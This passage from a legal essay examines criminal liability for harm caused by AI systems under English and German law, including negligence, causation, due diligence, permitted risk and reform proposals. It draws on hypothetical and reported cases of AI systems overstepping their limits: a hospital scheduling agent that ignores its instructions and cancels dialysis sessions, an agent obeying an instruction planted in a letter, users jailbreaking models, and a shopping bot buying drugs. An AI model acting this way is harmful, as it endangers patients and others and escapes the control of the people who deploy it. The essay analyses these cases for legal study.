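2. It knew that the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true.
3. It intended the statement to induce somebody to enter into a financial agreement, or was reckless about whether it might.

The Commission assumes the first point in the prosecution's favour by treating the system's messages as the company's statements. The third should be fairly easy to prove, since companies write to potential investors hoping they will invest. The second is harder to prove. Nobody knew of the false statements, and a risk that seemed very small may have been reasonable to take, depending on how the company developed, trained and deployed the system. If the prosecution could not prove the second point, nobody would be guilty of this offence, even though false statements had persuaded people to invest.

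A prosecutor would look for somebody who had suspected the truth, because English courts can treat people who deliberately avoid confirming an obvious fact as if they knew it. A manager who had heard complaints about the messages and chose not to read them would therefore risk being treated as knowing what they contained, while one who honestly suspected nothing would not.

Denying the fault element gives a company much of what it would want from an automatism-style plea. The company can rely on nobody there having had the false statements in mind, even if somebody could have switched the system off at any moment. This defence is useless only where the offence has no fault element.

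### Gross negligence manslaughter

An engineer or manager at the hospital developer could face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter even if they were unaware of any danger. The prosecution would have to prove the elements listed in *Broughton*, including a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the breach of duty caused the death. It would also have to persuade the jury that the breach was bad enough to be a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the classic wording from *R v Bateman* (1925), which requires "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that the conduct amounts to a crime. Critics call this test circular, because it tells jurors to convict if they think the conduct is criminal. In practice the test helps the defence, since jurors can accept that somebody was careless and still acquit.

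In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had become disconnected during an operation. Adomako was there to watch over that patient. His position is much closer to that of a developer's engineer who ignored an alert about dialysis while on shift than to that of one who was asleep at home and not on call.

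*R v Rose* (2017) helps defendants who failed to look for a danger. An optometrist failed to examine the backs of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a build-up of fluid in his brain, which killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly. The same reasoning would help the head of product, much as *Kuddus* would, even if the developer should have tested the agent more thoroughly.

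The prosecution would have to argue that the danger was obvious without further tests. The head of product knew that the customers were hospitals, that some hospital appointments keep people alive, and that only a written instruction kept the agent from changing any other booking its account could edit. This is a respectable argument, especially after the eye-clinic report, but it may not make jurors sure. A corporate manslaughter charge would be more promising, because one manager's ignorance would not decide it.

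### Blaming an intervening cause

If an outsider's or a user's act led to the harm, the developer could argue that it was an intervening cause. According to the Law Commission, the act would have to be unconnected with the developer's own conduct. Gless and colleagues give the example of a driver who injures a man in a traffic accident. The man goes to hospital and dies there in a fire set by an arsonist. He would not have been there without the accident, but the law may well not attribute his death to the driver.

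English courts give particular weight to free human choices. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the other man had made a free and informed decision to inject. A user who deliberately gets round an AI system's safeguards (known as jailbreaking) to commit a crime makes the same kind of decision.

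Krook would allow a developer to rely on a jailbreak only if it could prove the user's identity and that the user had jailbroken the model, and possibly also that it had adequate safeguards. Only sophisticated attempts would count, so that developers could not benefit from weak security. Krook is discussing negligence claims, whereas in a prosecution the Crown has to prove causation, so the developer would need only enough evidence to raise a doubt. Even so, a developer that could not say who had attacked its system, or how, would struggle to convince a jury.

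An outsider's attack is not always a defence. In *Empress Car Company v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a company kept diesel in a tank whose tap had no lock. The tank stood inside a protective wall, but the company had run a pipe from it to a drum outside. An unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel overflowed from the drum and ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution, a strict-liability offence, because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life and only something extraordinary would have broken the chain of causation.

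Suppose a stranger had hidden an instruction in a patient's referral letter and the hospital agent had obeyed it. Developers knew about prompt injection by 2026, so under *Empress* the attack would be closer to vandalism than to an extraordinary event. The Lords said in *Kennedy* that *Empress* did not lay down a general rule for all crimes, so the developer would have a better chance on a manslaughter charge. But the prosecution could argue that the developer's duty of care included protecting patients against planted instructions.

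The developer would have a much weaker case for arguing that the agent's own output broke the chain of causation. *Kennedy* rests on respect for the choices of informed adults, and an agent is not a person whose choices the law has to respect. Its output is also connected to the developer's conduct, since the developer trained it and put it to work. Even Muhammed's burst tyre, which nobody had chosen, did not break the chain.

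Gless and colleagues give two reasons why a robot's act should not automatically protect the people behind it. First, a car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement may seem to have made its own decision when the real cause was bad programming. Second, nobody can convict the robot, so if its act broke the chain of causation, there might be nobody to convict. The first reason is persuasive, but the second would apply equally to a bolt of lightning, which nobody can prosecute but which can break the chain if it was not foreseeable.

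The developer has a better causation argument if nobody can explain why the agent cancelled the dialysis sessions. The prosecution has to prove that the death would not have happened but for the developer's conduct, and it may be impossible to say whether different training would have prevented it. A sensible prosecutor would therefore base the case on the lack of an automatic block rather than on the training, because a block would have stopped the cancellations whatever their cause.

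### Proving due diligence

Some statutes create an offence with no fault element but provide a defence for defendants who prove that they took proper care. English law has no general defence of this kind, so the developer could use one only if the statute creating the offence provided it.

The best-known case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant put out packets at the full price and the manager failed to check. The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 gave Tesco a defence if it could prove that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident, another person's default or "some other cause beyond his control", and that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The House of Lords held that the manager was "another person" and that Tesco's system of supervision was enough to show due diligence.

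The words about a cause beyond the defendant's control are probably the closest an English statute comes to an automatism-style plea for companies. A developer could not call its agent "another person", but it could argue that the agent's departure from instructions was an accident or a cause beyond the developer's control. The developer would still have to prove its precautions on the balance of probabilities, a burden that the automatism-style plea was meant to avoid.

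The American Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, has a narrower version. Gless and colleagues explain that a company can escape liability by proving that the senior manager responsible for supervising the relevant area used due diligence to prevent the offence. This defence does not apply to strict-liability offences, where a developer would need it most.

If Parliament made developers liable for their agents' acts, a due diligence defence would be an obvious addition. The hospital developer would then produce its 1,000 clean trials, and the prosecution would argue that a company relying on a sentence of instructions to protect dialysis patients had not taken *all* reasonable precautions. With the eye-clinic report in evidence, the defence would almost certainly fail.

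### Permitted risk and the Aschaffenburg case

In 2012 a driver had a stroke while entering Alzenau, a town near Aschaffenburg in Germany. He lost consciousness but kept hold of the steering wheel and jerked the car to the right. According to Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*, the car would have ended up in the bushes, probably without hurting anybody. But its lane-keeping assistant steered it back onto the road. The car continued into the town centre at high speed and killed a young woman and her child.

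*Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) describes the driver's illness as a heart attack and adds that the car injured the child's father before it hit a wall. The driver was not criminally liable because he was unconscious. The remaining possible defendant was the manufacturer, whose system had worked as its designers intended and had steered the car towards pedestrians while the driver was unconscious.

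The Aschaffenburg prosecutors relied on two ideas from German criminal law to conclude that the manufacturer had not breached its duty of care. Under "social adequacy", conduct is not wrongful if society accepts it as a normal part of life. The "protective purpose of the norm" limits responsibility to the kind of harm that the relevant rule exists to prevent. Selling cars with lane-keeping assistance was normal and useful, even though the assistance could occasionally make an accident worse.

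German lawyers discuss such cases under the heading of permitted risk. Every useful technology eventually hurts somebody, and a person who uses it with proper care is not negligent just because the harm was predictable. Gless and colleagues point out that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, yet nobody proposes to prosecute carmakers for selling ordinary cars. They suggest that people who produce or operate robots should be able to rely on a similar tolerance if they use the best available knowledge and technology to build, program, test and monitor them. Any remaining harm would result from a risk that society had accepted. The law would tolerate more risk from more useful machines, so a toy would have to meet a stricter standard than a self-driving car.

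The tolerance ends if the producer neglects its duty to monitor the product and, if necessary, withdraw it. If a carmaker keeps selling a self-driving car after malfunctions it can neither explain nor fix, and somebody dies, Gless and colleagues think the people responsible could be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide.

The standard also rises as technology improves. Kızılırmak notes that lane-keeping systems in 2012 could not take over from a driver who had a medical emergency, but newer cars can. A manufacturer that left out this feature today would have a much weaker defence, partly because manufacturers can now learn from Aschaffenburg. Kızılırmak makes the same point about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from its users in 2016. By 2025, releasing a public chatbot without safeguards against this would have been a design flaw.

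A developer can easily abuse an argument based on social benefits. Krook objects that AI companies claim to foresee enormous benefits while insisting that nobody can foresee the harm. His objection is fair when a company vaguely promises to cure cancer, but weaker when the system is a scheduling agent, because a hospital can measure the agent's effect on waiting lists.

In a German court, the defendants would be individuals at the hospital developer, because Germany does not convict companies of crimes, though it can fine them administratively. They could argue that shorter waiting lists help thousands of patients and that this benefit justifies tolerating a rare scheduling error. The prosecution would answer that the Aschaffenburg manufacturer could not have fitted a feature that did not yet exist, whereas the hospital developer could have used an automatic block, which was ordinary technology.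 Permitted risk covers the danger that remains after proper precautions, and this danger remained because the developer had omitted a proper precaution.

### Whether a liability gap remains

With all these defences available, an AI system will sometimes do serious harm for which nobody is criminally liable. Lawyers call this a liability gap. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the term "Hard AI Crime" for conduct that would be criminal if a person had done it, but for which no identifiable person deserves blame.

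Abbott and Sarch's first example is Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin a week for an art project. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport from an online marketplace, and Swiss police seized it along with the purchases. They then imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms, learns to look for bargains on other websites and ends up buying Ecstasy. If its developers could not reasonably have foreseen the drug purchase, they have committed no obvious crime.

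The size of the gap is disputed. Krook examines five scenarios in which an AI agent takes part in a crime, with four possible defendants in each: the user, the agent, the developer and a person the agent hires. The defendant is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the defendant is not liable or probably not. Five of those nine involve the agent, which cannot be convicted of anything, so only four involve the other possible defendants. Kızılırmak reports a widely held view that existing criminal law can deal with most AI cases without significant gaps.

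A gap in liability is not necessarily a fault in the law. The Law Commission points out that people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable, and that the question is whether a particular gap defeats the purpose of imposing liability. Criminal law exists largely to punish blameworthy conduct. If the hospital developer had tested its agent thoroughly, installed a block and watched the logs, and a patient had still died, an acquittal would be the right result. The patient's family would need compensation, but that is a reason to improve civil law or insurance.

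The gap is harder to defend when several people were each slightly careless but none was careless enough to convict. Gless and colleagues also worry that public support for robots could collapse if nobody were ever held responsible for serious harm. That is a reason to make somebody responsible for supervision, but not to convict people who did nothing wrong.

### A new negligence offence

The broadest proposal would make it a crime to develop a system that foreseeably creates some risk of serious harm, even if nobody could foresee the particular harm. Abbott and Sarch reject this because every technology carries some risk. Under such a law, most early developers of the internet would probably have been guilty.

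Abbott and Sarch prefer to name a "Responsible Person" for each AI system. For a commercial product this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner, or failing that the developer, or failing that the user. The Responsible Person would have legal duties to supervise the system and would commit an offence by neglecting them. Abbott and Sarch also considered a compulsory register, but even a simple program can do unexpected harm, so the register might have to include almost everything. They warn that if companies could choose the Responsible Person, they could nominate a junior employee as a scapegoat.

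This looks like the most useful reform for the hospital case. The prosecution could charge the developer with leaving its agent unwatched all weekend and would not have to prove an obvious risk of death. The offence would also punish a human failure, so the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. The duty would be hard to draft. If a law required "reasonable supervision", a small company might struggle to tell whether it needed an engineer on call at two in the morning.

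### Strict liability and insurance

Krook proposes strict-liability offences for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole, and compares these developers to chemical companies that pollute a river. The threat of conviction might make developers more careful. But Krook concedes that people still find ways to jailbreak AI models after many years of safety research, so a developer could do everything possible and still be convicted.

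Abbott and Sarch object that strict criminal liability would punish innocent people. They would consider it only as a last resort, preferably with fines rather than prison, and they doubt that AI in general is dangerous enough to justify it. They add that in some fields it may soon be unreasonable not to use AI, because the human alternative is more dangerous.

Strict liability is easier to defend in civil law, where insurance can spread the cost. Kızılırmak notes that the Aschaffenburg deaths raised no serious problem of civil liability, because German road traffic law already imposes strict liability. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is similar. The insurer pays the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Gless and colleagues mention a compensation fund as another possibility.

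A scheme like this for hospital software would pay the dialysis patient's family without a long argument about the agent's training, but a careless developer might treat the premiums as a business expense. Insurers could charge more for an agent without an automatic block, but only if they had enough data to price the risk. The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make suitable insurance difficult to obtain.

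### Legal personality for AI

The most radical proposal is to make some AI systems legal persons, so that courts could hold the systems themselves liable. Companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand are already legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, and the idea has since made little progress.

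According to the Law Commission, giving AI systems legal personality could fill liability gaps and encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities. It might also give the systems a reason to avoid causing harm. A system could have duties without having a person's rights, though Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow, as they did for American companies.

Punishing such a person would be difficult. Krook points out that if a court banned one copy of an agent, its user could start another. If the court banned the whole model, it would shut down thousands of copies that had done nothing wrong. A fine would work only if the agent had money, so somebody would have to decide how much to give it and who should top up the funds.

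The Law Commission also warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields". If Parliament made the scheduling agent a legal person with no money, the developer could argue that the agent, not the developer, had cancelled the appointments. The patient's family could then win a judgment against the agent and receive nothing.
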